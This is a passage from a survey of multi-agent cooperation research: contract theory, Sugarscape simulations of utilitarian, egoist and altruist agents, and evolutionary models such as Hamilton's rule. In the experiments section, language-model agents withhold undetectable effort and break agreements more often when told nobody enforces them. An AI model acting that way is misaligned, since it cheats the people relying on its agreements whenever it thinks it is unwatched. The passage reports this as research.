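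The assumption fails if the contract can cover everything relevant, or if it can impose unlimited penalties for the acts that need deterring. Huang and colleagues accept this but consider such contracts unrealistic. In their May 2026 preprint, they claim that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss. The abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* listed by the ICML conference uses "common" instead, which seems safer.

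#### How prosocial agents close the gap

Prosocial agents in this model add λ times the group's total to their own payoff, so λ is the same as Apt and Schäfer's α. If λ is high enough, the best joint action becomes an equilibrium in every situation. Even when λ is extremely high, these agents are close to utilitarians rather than pure altruists.

The result requires agents who can recognise the best joint action, so they must know things that the contract can't depend on. This is plausible for hidden effort, because each agent knows how hard it is working. The theory also assumes that all agents have the same λ.

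Huang and colleagues define a social dilemma in a way that rules out the drivers' problem. In their definition, switching from defection to cooperation raises the total payoff whatever the others do, so a utilitarian always cooperates. Neither route in the driving example has this property, because the benefit of switching depends on who else switches. Huang and colleagues also prove that in dilemmas where an agent always gains by defecting, every agent gets more when all cooperate than when all defect.

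#### Experiments with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested five language models, from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 (2026), in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other player cooperates too. Two copies of a model played each game once, after reading a business scenario and the payoffs. In the harder version, each agent chose both an action and a level of effort that could not be detected under the contract. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, others to maximise the group's total, and a third set received no instruction about whose payoff mattered.

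The agents played without a contract, with an unenforced written agreement, or with an agreement that a coding model turned into an enforced program. The table shows the percentage of Prisoner's Dilemmas with hidden effort in which the pair achieved the highest total, averaged over the five models.

| Contract | Selfish | No instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Written, not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
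| Enforced by code | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Even with enforced contracts, prosocial pairs did better than selfish ones by about 60 percentage points. In the version without hidden effort, the gap was only 16 points and could have been due to chance. Selfish agents bound by enforced contracts chose the cooperative action 82% of the time but often withheld effort, as the theory predicts. In the Stag Hunt, they cooperated 98% of the time but reached the highest total in only about a third of games.

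The prosocial scores are less surprising than they look, because the agents could see the payoffs and were told to maximise the total, so they mainly needed to read the table correctly. More interestingly, an unenforced agreement raised the success of agents with no instruction from 9% to 89%, although they too could have shirked without detection. Contracts failed badly only with agents that had been told to be selfish.

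Huang and colleagues also estimated λ for each model from its uninstructed choices in the simpler games without contracts. λ was at or near zero for four of the five models, which makes them close to egoists. GPT-4o's λ was at least 4.1, which corresponds to an s of at most 0.55. These estimates don't capture how much better most of the models behaved once they had made an agreement.

#### Experiments with a shared lake

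In a second set of experiments, based on the fishing simulation GovSim, five agents fished a lake for up to 12 months. The lake held at most 100 tons of fish, and the remaining stock doubled each month up to that limit. Together, the agents could therefore take 50 tons a month without depleting the stock, for a maximum of 600 tons over 12 months. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the fishery collapsed. In a less predictable version, the stock grew by a factor of either 1.5 or 2.5.

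Huang and colleagues varied the number of prosocial agents from none to five. Averaged over all contract types, replacing five selfish agents with prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons, kept the fishery going 4.2 months longer, and made the shares of the catch slightly more equal. Unenforced agreements raised the total catch by only about 30 tons.

Enforced contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons in the predictable lake. This result doesn't support the theorem, because a perfect contract was possible there but the agents wrote poor ones. They often set catch limits far too low, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was provably inefficient. Better negotiators might have narrowed the gap without becoming less selfish.

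Expecting enforcement seemed to matter in itself. In a small additional test, Grok 4.1 Fast broke a fixed agreement in 27% of its choices in the simpler games when told that nobody would enforce it, and in 4% when told that somebody would. In the fishing simulation, the rates were 85% and 51%. Egoists who fear sanctions should behave this way, but a test of one model can't show that other models would.

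#### Prosocial agents among selfish ones

The theorem does not protect a prosocial agent from an egoist. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a utilitarian still cooperates and gets 0, while the egoist gets 5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that in the fishery, a single selfish agent can cause a collapse while doing better than the others. If successful behaviour spreads, prosocial agents may also struggle to survive in such a population. Huang and colleagues suggest that software agents could inspect one another's code before agreeing to cooperate. This would give them a reliable way to recognise one another, which Gauthier's conditional cooperators need and people mostly lack.

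## Societies of rule-following agents: the Sugarscape experiments

The proofs above mostly concern players who choose once and know the payoffs. Sugarscape simulates a society of hundreds of agents on a grid. They eat, breed, trade, and kill one another over at least fifty lifetimes, and what an agent gives up by helping a neighbour changes from one move to the next. The agents follow fixed rules and do not learn, so if two societies start from the same position and end differently, the cause must be whatever the experimenter changed.

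### The world and its rules

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell proposed Sugarscape in 1996 for experiments in economics and other social sciences. Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape* describes the simplest version, in which agents wander over a grid collecting sugar that represents wealth. Kremer-Herman and Gupta (2023), in *Replacing Sugarscape*, rebuilt the full model as free software. Each cell of their grid can hold sugar and spice, and regrows what agents take. The grid wraps around, so an agent that walks off the western edge reappears on the eastern edge.

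Every agent has a metabolism, the amount of sugar and spice it uses at each step, and dies if it runs out of either. Its vision determines how far away it can see food. At each step the agents take turns in random order, and each one eats from its stores, moves to a new cell and gathers the food there. Two neighbours of fertile age can have a child if each can spare enough sugar and spice for the child's initial stores. Neighbours also trade with each other, make loans and pass on diseases, some of which raise an agent's metabolism or shorten its vision.

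Each agent carries a string of bits that represents its culture and determines its tribe. Neighbours flip one another's bits, so an agent can change tribe during its life. An agent may kill a poorer member of another tribe, and the attack always succeeds. The killer moves into the victim's cell and takes its stores up to a fixed limit, called the loot, and anything above that limit vanishes.

Kremer-Herman and Gupta checked three of the original results on 20 extra seeds. Seasonal migration appeared in all 20, the expected spread of disease in 18 and the expected swings in population in 16. They found no seed that reproduced Epstein and Axtell's finding that trade and lending let the grid support 10% to 25% more agents. Their program is therefore close to the 1996 model but not identical.

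### Bentham's calculus as a decision rule

By default, a Sugarscape agent moves to the cell that offers the most sugar and spice at once. Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, replaced this rule with a coded version of Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and pains. Before moving, an agent works through five steps:

1. List the cells it could move to.
2. For each cell, identify the agents that the move would affect most, including itself.
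3. Estimate how much happiness each of them would gain or lose.
4. Multiply its own figure by s and everyone else's by 1 − s, and add up the results.
5. Move to the cell with the highest score.

The estimate in the third step comes from the equation

h = cp[e(i + d) + γe_f(i_f + d_f)].

The letters stand for Bentham's variables. The intensity i and duration d describe the immediate pleasure or pain, and the extent e is how widely it is felt. The same letters with the subscript f describe what is likely to follow. The certainty c (not the cost of giving here) and the nearness in time p scale the whole estimate. Kremer-Herman and colleagues set γ to 0.5, so the future counts for half as much as the present. The future part of the equation also covers Bentham's other two variables, which are whether a pleasure leads to further pleasures and whether pain follows it.

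The program scores happiness as a relative gain or loss of sugar and spice, so killing a neighbour is bad only because somebody loses resources. Bentham's idea of pleasure was much broader, and Kremer-Herman and colleagues acknowledge that they capture only a fraction of it.

Suppose agent A has two neighbours, B and C, and can reach three cells. For simplicity, let c, p, e and e_f all be 1. If A takes the rich cell, i + d is 6 and i_f + d_f is 4, so A's happiness is 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. But B needed that cell and loses 9, while C loses 2. The table gives invented figures for all three moves and the score each kind of agent would calculate.

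| A's move | A | B | C | Egoist (s = 1) | Utilitarian (s = 0.5) | Altruist (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich cell | +8 | −9 | −2 | **8** | −1.5 | −11 |
| Modest cell | +4 | 0 | −1 | 4 | **1.5** | −1 |
| Barren cell | −6 | +1 | +1 | −6 | −2 | **2** |

The egoist takes the rich cell, the utilitarian takes the modest one, and the altruist takes the barren one. The altruist gives up 10 units by choosing the barren cell over the modest one so that its neighbours can have 3 more.

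According to Kremer-Herman and Gupta, the program also divides each score by the size of the agent's neighbourhood. This scales the agent's own share as well as the others', so it does not turn the sum of the others' happiness into a mean. If the neighbourhood is the same size for every move, the division doesn't affect the agent's choice.

### A hundred seeds at every level of selfishness

In their 2024 study, Kremer-Herman and Gupta tried every value of s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, using the same 100 seeds for each value, for 10,100 runs in total. Each run started with a society of 250 agents, all with the same s, and lasted 5,000 steps. No agent could live for more than 100 steps. In the table, a society grew if it ended with more than 250 agents.

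| Selfishness factor | Grew (%) | Survived without growing (%) | Died out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruists) | 31.0 | 2.0 | 67.0 |
| 0.01–0.05 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.06–0.20 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.21–0.25 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.26–0.30 | 98.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.31–0.45 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.46–0.49 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 (utilitarians) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.51–0.55 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
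| 0.56–0.65 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.66–0.70 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.71–0.75 | 98.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.76–0.80 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.81–0.85 | 94.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.86–0.90 | 77.2 | 1.8 | 21.0 |
| 0.91–0.95 | 42.4 | 1.6 | 56.0 |
| 0.96–0.99 | 32.5 | 0.8 | 66.7 |
| 1 (egoists) | 36.0 | 2.0 | 62.0 |

Two-thirds of the purely altruistic societies died out, but almost none did once agents gave themselves a small weight, s. Only five of the 500 runs with s between 0.01 and 0.05 ended in extinction. Even if all five happened at s = 0.01, the extinction rate there would be 5% (own calculation). The change is more gradual at the selfish end, where the extinction rate rises above s = 0.8 and levels off at around two-thirds near s = 1.

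No extinctions occurred at s = 0.5, but this could be due to chance. If the true extinction rate were 1.2%, the rate for s between 0.31 and 0.45, 100 independent runs would still have about a 30% chance of containing no extinctions (own calculation). With 100 seeds, the experiment could not reliably distinguish the survival rate of utilitarians from that of agents who were 95% altruistic or 75% selfish. The results therefore support giving some weight to oneself and some to others, but not equal weights in particular. They also don't establish whether survival is a fair measure for comparing the doctrines.

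Kremer-Herman and Gupta also measured population, average wealth, how long agents could live on their stores, deaths from hunger and combat, and age at death. Societies in the middle of the range did well on all of these except wealth. Average wealth was higher at the two extremes because the poorest agents had died early and the few survivors had most of the grid to themselves, so judging by average wealth alone would favor the societies that had lost most of their members.

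### How altruists and egoists die out

A pure altruist moves wherever its neighbours would benefit most, even if it gets nothing to eat there. Kremer-Herman and colleagues found that altruists often starved voluntarily or moved within reach of an attacker. Since every agent put its neighbours first on its own turn, many made sacrifices that nobody took advantage of. This result resembles Spencer's objection that a society of altruists has nobody willing to receive.

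Egoists die out because they kill. Agents start in random cells, so some begin on barren ground next to members of other tribes, where killing and robbing a neighbour can be the quickest way to get food. If the victim holds 20 units and the loot limit is 2, the killer gains 2 units and the other 18 vanish. An egoist counts only its own gain, while a utilitarian also counts the victim's loss and so kills much less often. Kremer-Herman and colleagues call this early phase the "murderous period". Survivors tend to be young, rich and from whichever tribe has become dominant.

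Selfish societies also depend more on luck. Above s = 0.8, results vary more and more between seeds. Where food was nearby, some selfish societies survived the killing and recovered, but on harsher ground they usually didn't. Less selfish societies survived on nearly all of the same seeds.

### Why a 1% weight on oneself is enough

Kremer-Herman and Gupta's explanation is that a little self-interest stops agents from sacrificing themselves for trivial gains to others. The giving rule suggests that this explanation is incomplete (own analysis). An agent gives when (1 − s)b > s·c, so at s = 0.01 it accepts any loss up to 99 times what the others gain. In the worked move, this agent would score the barren cell at 1.92 and the modest cell at −0.95, so it would go to the barren cell, as the pure altruist does.

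Giving a pure altruist a 1% weight on itself can change its choice in two situations. The first is when its loss is more than 99 times the others' gain, as when it would die to spare a neighbour a very minor inconvenience. The second is when its options are equally good for everyone else. For example, a pure altruist with nobody nearby scores every cell 0, so it has no reason to prefer food to bare ground. With any positive weight on itself, it would choose the food.

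Ties may well matter more. Many moves on a thinly populated grid make no difference to anyone else, and an agent that keeps passing up food then will starve without helping anybody. This would fit the observation that altruists died even when nobody benefited.

Running societies with s = 0.0001 could distinguish the two explanations. These agents would break ties in their own favour but accept losses of up to 9,999 times the others' gain. If their societies survived, the main problem would be ties, and if they died out, it would be extreme sacrifices. The smallest positive value of s in the 2024 experiments was 0.01, which can't separate the two explanations.

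A far-sighted altruist that was alone would eat so that it could help someone later. The coded altruist estimates how a move affects its neighbours' sugar and spice, but there is no sign that it considers how many neighbours it could help if it stayed alive. Kremer-Herman and colleagues list the secondary effects of decisions among possible additions to the program. The 67% extinction rate may therefore reflect short-sightedness as much as altruism.

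### Why tolerance of selfishness should depend on neighbours

The giving rule may also explain why societies could tolerate selfishness as high as 0.8 (own analysis). Suppose a move would gain an agent 1 unit and make each of n neighbours lose 1 unit. The agent holds back if (1 − s)n > s, or equivalently if s < n/(n + 1).

| Neighbours who would lose | The agent holds back if s is below |
|---|---|
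| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0.95 |

With four neighbours, the threshold is 0.8, which is about where the societies began to fail. This could easily be a coincidence, because the gains, the losses and the number of agents affected all vary from move to move in Sugarscape. But the formula implies that a crowded society should tolerate more selfishness than a sparse one, since many small losses together outweigh one agent's gain.

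It also suggests how a collapse could reinforce itself. In this example, an agent with s = 0.85 holds back if it has six neighbours, but not if it has three. If early deaths halve the number of neighbours, the survivors start doing things they would have avoided, and more agents die. A society's fate would then depend heavily on its first few hundred steps, which is what Kremer-Herman and Gupta observed at high values of s.

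Experimenters could test this by changing the number of agents on the same grid. They could also replace the sum of the neighbours' happiness with the mean, which would keep the threshold in the example at 0.5 for any number of neighbours. Kremer-Herman and Gupta recommend, from their results, between 10% and 80% greed, and hope that such experiments will lead to guidelines for individual agents. If the analysis here is right, the upper figure holds only for this formula and for societies about as crowded as theirs.

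### The same comparison with 500 seeds

Kremer-Herman and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 seeds. They included a society that followed the original Sugarscape rule of taking the most food at once, alongside the coded egoists, altruists and utilitarians. The settings included three tribes and 50 diseases at the start.

The utilitarian population settled at more than three times the size of any other. More than half of the societies of every other kind collapsed, and the survivors were still much smaller than the utilitarian societies. Egoists did somewhat better than agents with the original rule, probably because the coded calculus makes them look ahead, while altruists did slightly worse. The results barely changed when the team ran the societies for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000, so a society that had lasted 5,000 steps was very likely to keep going.

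Utilitarian societies had a slightly higher death rate than the others once the early killing was over. Kremer-Herman and colleagues explain that what an agent's neighbours stand to gain can outweigh its own death, and that some agents die early so that others can have their wealth. They recognise this as a standard objection to Bentham's theory. However, utilitarian agents died much older on average. In the 100-seed study, which left out deaths from old age, societies near the middle of the range had low death rates.

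The ranking is more dependable than the size of the gaps, which *Blueprints for Machine Ethics* reports inconsistently. In its introduction, utilitarian societies are more than twice as likely to survive as the others, but in its conclusion they are more than three times as likely.

### Mixing egoists with utilitarians

Real societies contain people with different values, so Kremer-Herman and colleagues also mixed egoists and utilitarians. They varied the utilitarians' share of the starting population from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, again with 500 seeds.

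When at least 40% of agents were utilitarians, more than half of the societies ended with more agents than they started with. At 60%, about three-quarters did, and the results depended much less on the seed. Average wealth stayed close to that of egoist societies until utilitarians made up about 40% of the population, then fell towards the lower level of utilitarian societies as the population grew.

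These mixtures did much worse than uniform societies with the same average selfishness (own calculation from the two studies):

| Starting mixture | Average s | Mixed societies that grew | Uniform societies with similar s that grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% utilitarians, 60% egoists | 0.8 | just over half | 99.0% |
| 60% utilitarians, 40% egoists | 0.7 | about three-quarters | 98.8% |

A society in which every agent is mostly selfish is therefore much safer than one in which some agents are fair and the rest are pure egoists. Unlike a pure egoist, an agent with s = 0.8 will still hold back if its neighbours would lose enough. This is a good reason not to describe a population by its average s alone.

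Kremer-Herman and colleagues report results for whole societies, but not separately for the egoists and utilitarians within them. We therefore can't tell whether the egoists gained at the utilitarians' expense, as we would expect from game theory. They also left altruists out of the mixed societies because purely altruistic societies had done so badly. A few altruists among other agents might do much more good than a whole society of them, since the others would accept what they gave up, but they might also be the first to die.

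### Agents that adjust their own selfishness

People often become more selfish when they are desperate. In their 2025 study *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents*, Kremer-Herman and Jiang built a simple version of this into Sugarscape. At the end of its turn, each agent works out how many steps it could live on its current stores. If this number has fallen since the previous turn, the agent raises its s by 0.01. Otherwise, it lowers its s by 0.01.

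Kremer-Herman and Jiang ran 200 seeds with agents that started as altruists, utilitarians or egoists. They fixed s in half of the societies and let it change in the other half.

| Starting point | Extinct with fixed s (of 200) | Extinct with adjustable s (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist (s = 0) | 83 | 61 |
| Utilitarian (s = 0.5) | 0 | 13 |
| Egoist (s = 1) | 89 | 26 |

Adjustment helped the egoists most. Their societies were up to twice as large as those of fixed egoists, and they lived up to 1.7 times as long. Early in the simulation, the agents who survived the killing found plenty of food, so their stores grew and they became less selfish. The same process harmed the utilitarians, whose s fell below 0.5 during the most dangerous period. Altruists became only slightly more selfish at that stage, and Kremer-Herman and Jiang think this change was too small.

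The average s settled at about 0.52 in societies that started as egoist and about 0.25 in those that started as altruist. Kremer-Herman and Jiang see this as movement towards a balance between selfishness and selflessness. But their averages count extinct societies as zeros. The surviving societies settled at about 0.60 and 0.36 (own calculation). If the rule led agents to an ideal balance, both kinds of society should have settled at the same value. It seems more likely that s stops drifting at the point where agents' stores fall about as often as they don't, and that this point depends on the kind of society that has developed.

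The results for the fixed societies don't match the earlier ones very well. In the 2024 study, which used 100 seeds, 67% of altruist societies and 62% of egoist ones died out. In 2025, the figures were 41.5% and 44.5%. These differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance (own calculation). The two studies used different releases of the program, and Kremer-Herman and Jiang warn that newer releases give similar but not identical results. The order of altruists and egoists also reversed, so these experiments don't show which extreme is worse. Both did much worse than the utilitarians in both studies.

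All of these studies come from one group, the Digital Terraria Lab, and use versions of the same program. The group publishes the code and settings, and a given release always produces the same result from the same seed, so others can reproduce the runs exactly. Repeating the experiments in a separately written program would better test whether the findings depend on details of the code.

### Paying greedy agents a basic income

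A designer can't always choose the objectives of every agent in a shared environment. In *A Little Bit Goes a Long Way*, Milkowski, Gupta and Kremer-Herman (2025) asked whether changing the environment could make up for selfish agents. They gave every agent a regular payment of sugar and spice, modelled on universal basic income. Their "greedy" agents followed the original Sugarscape rule of taking the most food at once, so they were slightly simpler than the coded egoists.

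The agents lived on a grid of 50 by 50 cells and needed between 1 and 4 units of each resource per step. Milkowski and colleagues ran 200 seeds for each payment.

| Agents | Sugar and spice paid per step | Extinct (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | none | 2 |
| Greedy | none | 69 |
| Greedy | 1 of each | 2 |
| Greedy | 2 of each | 10 |
| Greedy | 3 of each | 56 |
| Greedy | 4 of each | 78 |
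| Greedy | 10 of each | 83 |

Giving agents 1 unit of each resource was enough for greedy societies to match utilitarian ones on survival. This fully fed only the agents with the lowest needs, so most still had to gather food, but it made starvation less likely and left more resources for having children. Greedy societies with this support also grew larger than the utilitarian ones.

Larger payments did harm because they helped disease spread. Illness raises an agent's metabolism, and without a payment many sick agents die before they can infect many others. When agents received 10 units of each resource per step, the sick stayed alive and went on infecting their neighbours. About three-quarters of the population in these societies carried at least one disease, and the average agent died at 30 steps, compared with 42 without payments. This result probably depends on how Sugarscape models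 disease, so it is only weak evidence against generous incomes for people.

Milkowski and colleagues also measured agents' happiness by adding up scores for family, friends, health, relative wealth and remorse for killing, with a maximum of 4 for these agents. Utilitarians averaged 2.15, greedy agents with the smallest payment 1.97, and greedy agents without a payment 1.33. This measure is broader than a count of sugar and spice, and utilitarians came out slightly ahead even though their decision rule ignored friends and remorse.

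### More tribes and more loot

Hobbes thought that selfish people could live together if someone changed their payoffs. A basic income does this by making agents less desperate, but it leaves the reward for killing in place. In another 2025 study, *A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict*, Kremer-Herman and Milkowski raised that reward by increasing the loot limit from 2 to 3. They also increased the number of tribes from three to four, which gave each agent more potential victims. The basic income was 1 unit of each resource per step, the amount that had worked best for survival.

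| Tribes | Loot limit | Greedy, no income | Greedy with income | Utilitarian, no income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

Each figure is the number of societies, out of 200, that died out. Among greedy agents with an income, adding one unit of loot raised extinctions from 4 to 117. Adding a tribe also raised extinctions, but by much less. No utilitarian society died out in any of the four settings.

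Utilitarians still fought, but with four tribes and a loot limit of 2, they had about half as much combat as the greedy agents in the first 25 steps. Their combat increased briefly later because more of their tribes had survived. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski report that combat killed nearly 17% of the greedy population at each of the first 25 steps. This must be closer to a peak than an average, since a steady loss of 17% per step would leave about two of the original 250 agents (own calculation, ignoring births).

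The utilitarians did better even though the comparison favoured the greedy agents. Nobody in Sugarscape pays taxes, so the greedy agents' income was extra food that the utilitarian societies never received. The utilitarians survived with less because they gave weight to their victims' losses. When the loot limit rose by one unit, a greedy agent counted the whole unit as a gain from killing, but for a utilitarian it was rarely enough to outweigh the victim's loss.

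## Evolutionary simulations: which objectives survive selection

An evolutionary simulation puts several types of agent in one population and lets the successful ones leave more copies. An objective can spread even though it makes the population poorer, or die out even though everyone would do better if they all had it. The Sugarscape experiments instead measured how a society fared when its agents had a given objective. Even when Kremer-Herman and colleagues mixed egoists with utilitarians, they did not report which type multiplied.

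The copying can stand for children inheriting from parents or for people imitating successful neighbours. In a common version, which Han, Duong and Perc (2024) use in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, a randomly chosen agent A looks at another agent B and adopts B's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

Here f_A and f_B are the agents' payoffs, and β sets how much the difference matters. At β = 0, A copies B half the time, whatever their payoffs. At β = 0.1, A copies B 73% of the time when B is 10 points ahead. Occasionally an agent switches to a random strategy instead, which brings back strategies that had died out.

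### What biologists mean by altruism

In biology, an altruistic act helps another individual but lowers the actor's fitness, which is roughly the number of copies it can expect to leave. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* contrasts this with cooperation, which raises the fitness of both individuals. These definitions depend on how an act affects fitness, regardless of what the actor wants.

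An agent can therefore be an altruist in the ethical sense without acting altruistically in the biological sense. If an agent with s = 0 feeds a neighbour and later gets back more than it gave, it is an ethical altruist, but a biologist would call the act cooperation.

### Hamilton's rule in the donation game

In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton showed when biological altruism can spread, even though altruists reduce their own reproductive success to increase that of others. The donation game is enough to derive his result.

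Suppose a fraction p of a large population always gives and the rest never do. If pairs form at random, everyone has the same chance of meeting a giver, so givers always end up c behind. Now suppose that each agent meets a copy of itself with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) describe relatedness in this way in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*. The average payoffs are

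giver: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c

non-giver: b(1 − r)p.

The difference is rb − c, so giving spreads when

rb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, relatedness r has to exceed 1/3 for giving to spread, so it would spread among full siblings (r = 1/2) but not among cousins (r = 1/8).

An agent with selfishness factor s gives when (1 − s)b > s·c. By our conversion, this matches Hamilton's rule if s = 1/(1 + r). Selection would then produce agents that act like egoists toward strangers, give themselves a weight of 0.67 with siblings, and treat clones as a utilitarian would. Because r cannot exceed 1, selection in this game never favours giving when the giver loses more than the recipient gains. Pure altruists give in such cases whenever they can, so selection would work against them even in a population where agents mostly met their own kind.

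The derivation doesn't require the agents to be relatives, only that givers meet givers more often than non-givers do. *The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that in its most general form the rule covers every case of natural selection, including those where r is zero. Biologists disagree about how much the rule explains because it is so general.

### A test with foraging robots

Hamilton's rule is hard to test on animals because nobody can measure b and c precisely. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) set both values directly in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, using simulations of small wheeled robots.

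Eight robots and eight food items shared an arena with one white wall, and a robot earned a reward by pushing food to that wall. A small neural network controlled each robot. Two of its outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept the reward or shared it. A robot that kept the reward gained an amount c. If it shared, it gained nothing and the other seven robots split an amount b equally. The network's 33 connection weights were the robot's genes, and they started at random values, so the robots had to evolve both the ability to find food and a tendency to share it.

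Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. Robots with higher fitness were more likely to pass on their genes, which the program then recombined and mutated. Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by filling groups with different proportions of clones. They tried five levels of relatedness and five ratios of c to b, with 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations.

In every case, sharing became common once r exceeded c/b, as the rule predicts. When the two were equal, the level of sharing drifted but on average did not change from its starting level. Groups of unrelated robots evolved to share almost nothing even when c/b was 0.01, which made a shared item worth 100 times as much to the group as a kept one. Selection among unrelated agents can therefore fail to favor a behavior that would greatly increase total payoff if the agent that produces the gain doesn't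 receive it.

Hamilton's original derivation assumed that genes have small, separate effects, but in nearly 60% of the cases the team checked in the robots, the effect of a mutation depended on another gene. Hamilton's rule still worked, which is good evidence that it is robust to this kind of complexity. In nature, the value of a shared item often depends on how many others are sharing. It never did in this experiment, so the results can't show how well the simple rule would predict behaviour when it does.

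A second robot simulation gave a similar result. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with clones evolved to help their partners, while robots paired with random members of the population helped less often than they would have by accident.

### When selection favours an altruistic objective

Whereas the robots inherited behaviour, economists have also studied what happens when agents inherit objectives. Each agent does whatever best serves its objective, and its payoff determines how many copies it leaves. At first sight, egoists should always win, since only they try to maximise their own payoff.

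In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) showed that the answer depends on whether agents' efforts are strategic complements, meaning each works harder when the other does, or strategic substitutes, meaning each works less when the other works harder.

Suppose two partners choose efforts x and y. The first receives x(12 + 0.8y − x), and the second receives y(12 + 0.8x − y). The efforts are complements because each partner's work is more productive when the other works harder. Each partner knows the other's objective (own example and calculations).

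| Pair | Efforts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two egoists | 10 and 10 | 100 and 100 |
| Agent with s = 0.72 and an egoist | 12 and 10.8 | 103.7 and 116.6 |
| Two agents with s = 0.6 | 18 and 18 | 151.2 and 151.2 |

The agent with s = 0.72 works harder than would be best for itself, given its partner's effort. But the partner knows this and works harder too, and the altruist gains more from that than it loses through its own extra effort. The egoist in this pair does even better, but while altruists are rare, nearly all egoists meet other egoists and get 100. The altruist's 103.7 is therefore enough for it to spread. Selection in this game settles at s = 0.6. If the agents' efforts were substitutes, an egoist would respond to a generous partner by working less, and generosity would be a handicap.

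According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, later researchers extended the model to interactions in which one agent's action harms the other, and found that spiteful objectives could be stable there.

This advantage disappears if objectives are hidden. An egoist that mistakes its partner for another egoist keeps its effort at 10. The agent with s = 0.72 would then choose an effort of about 11.6 and get 97.6, which is less than egoists get with each other. Gauthier's conditional cooperators face a similar problem.

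### Hidden objectives and meeting one's own kind

Alger and Weibull (2013) asked in *Homo Moralis* which objectives survive when agents cannot see each other's. They let agents meet their own type more often than by chance. The index σ measures this tendency as the probability that a member of a very rare new type meets another member of that type. It is 0 if pairs form at random and 1/2 if siblings interact.

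The objective that survives is

u = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is an agent's payoff from doing x when its partner does y, and π(x, x) is what it would get if its partner also did x. The first term is ordinary self-interest, and the second is the standard Istrate's Kant-inspired agent uses. The agent's degree of morality is κ, which lies between 0 and 1.

Alger and Weibull proved that, under some technical conditions, agents with κ = σ can resist any rare newcomer that behaves differently. A newcomer doing x among residents who do y meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and its own type with probability σ, so its average payoff is (1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x). The residents already maximise this expression, so a newcomer that acts differently can only do worse.

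If σ is 0, this surviving type is an egoist. If σ is positive, egoists are vulnerable in games where they would act differently from the surviving type. In the donation game, an agent with κ = σ gives when σb > c, which is Hamilton's rule again. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alger and Weibull use payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 with 2 added to each. The surviving type always defects, as an egoist would, when σ is at most 1/4, and always cooperates when σ is at least 2/3. Between those values it chooses at random, and when σ is 1/2 it cooperates two-thirds of the time (own calculation from their formula).

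An agent of this moral type gives no weight to what its partner receives, so it is not an altruist. Akdeniz and colleagues argue against an apparent implication of Alger and Weibull's result, that the moral type should win when moral and altruistic agents behave differently. They found a game in which the moral type counts as stable only because the game has no equilibrium of the kind the definition considers, which leaves no payoffs to compare. They tried two ways of closing this loophole. With one, altruists did better as soon as the two types behaved differently, and with the other, the difference in behaviour almost vanished. It therefore seems safer to conclude that meeting one's own kind favours some departure from egoism than that it favours morality over altruism.

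### Family, memory and reputation on a grid

Theorists choose the value of σ, but in a simulated society it depends on which agents live near each other and what they know about each other. Spronck and Berendsen (2009) studied these conditions in *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, using a model partly inspired by Sugarscape. They ran 200 agents on a 30-by-30 grid for 20,000 rounds. Each agent had five to seven rules for when to wander, forage, steal or share. Stealing took 25 units of health from another agent, and sharing gave away a quarter of the sharer's own. Children inherited a mixture of their parents' rules, with occasional mutations.

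The table shows what adult agents did in the last 5,000 rounds, as a percentage of their actions. Wandering makes up the rest. Each row is an average over 20 surviving societies.

| Agents | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 53.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| With memory of past dealings | 62.4 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
| With a reputation based on their whole record | 62.3 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Friendly reputation for life after one gift | 55.7 | 37.8 | 3.7 |
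| Hostile reputation for life after one theft | 70.3 | 20.0 | 0.2 |
| With helpless children and a built-in parental instinct | 69.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| With helpless children, no instinct and no stealing | 82.1 | – | 15.5 |

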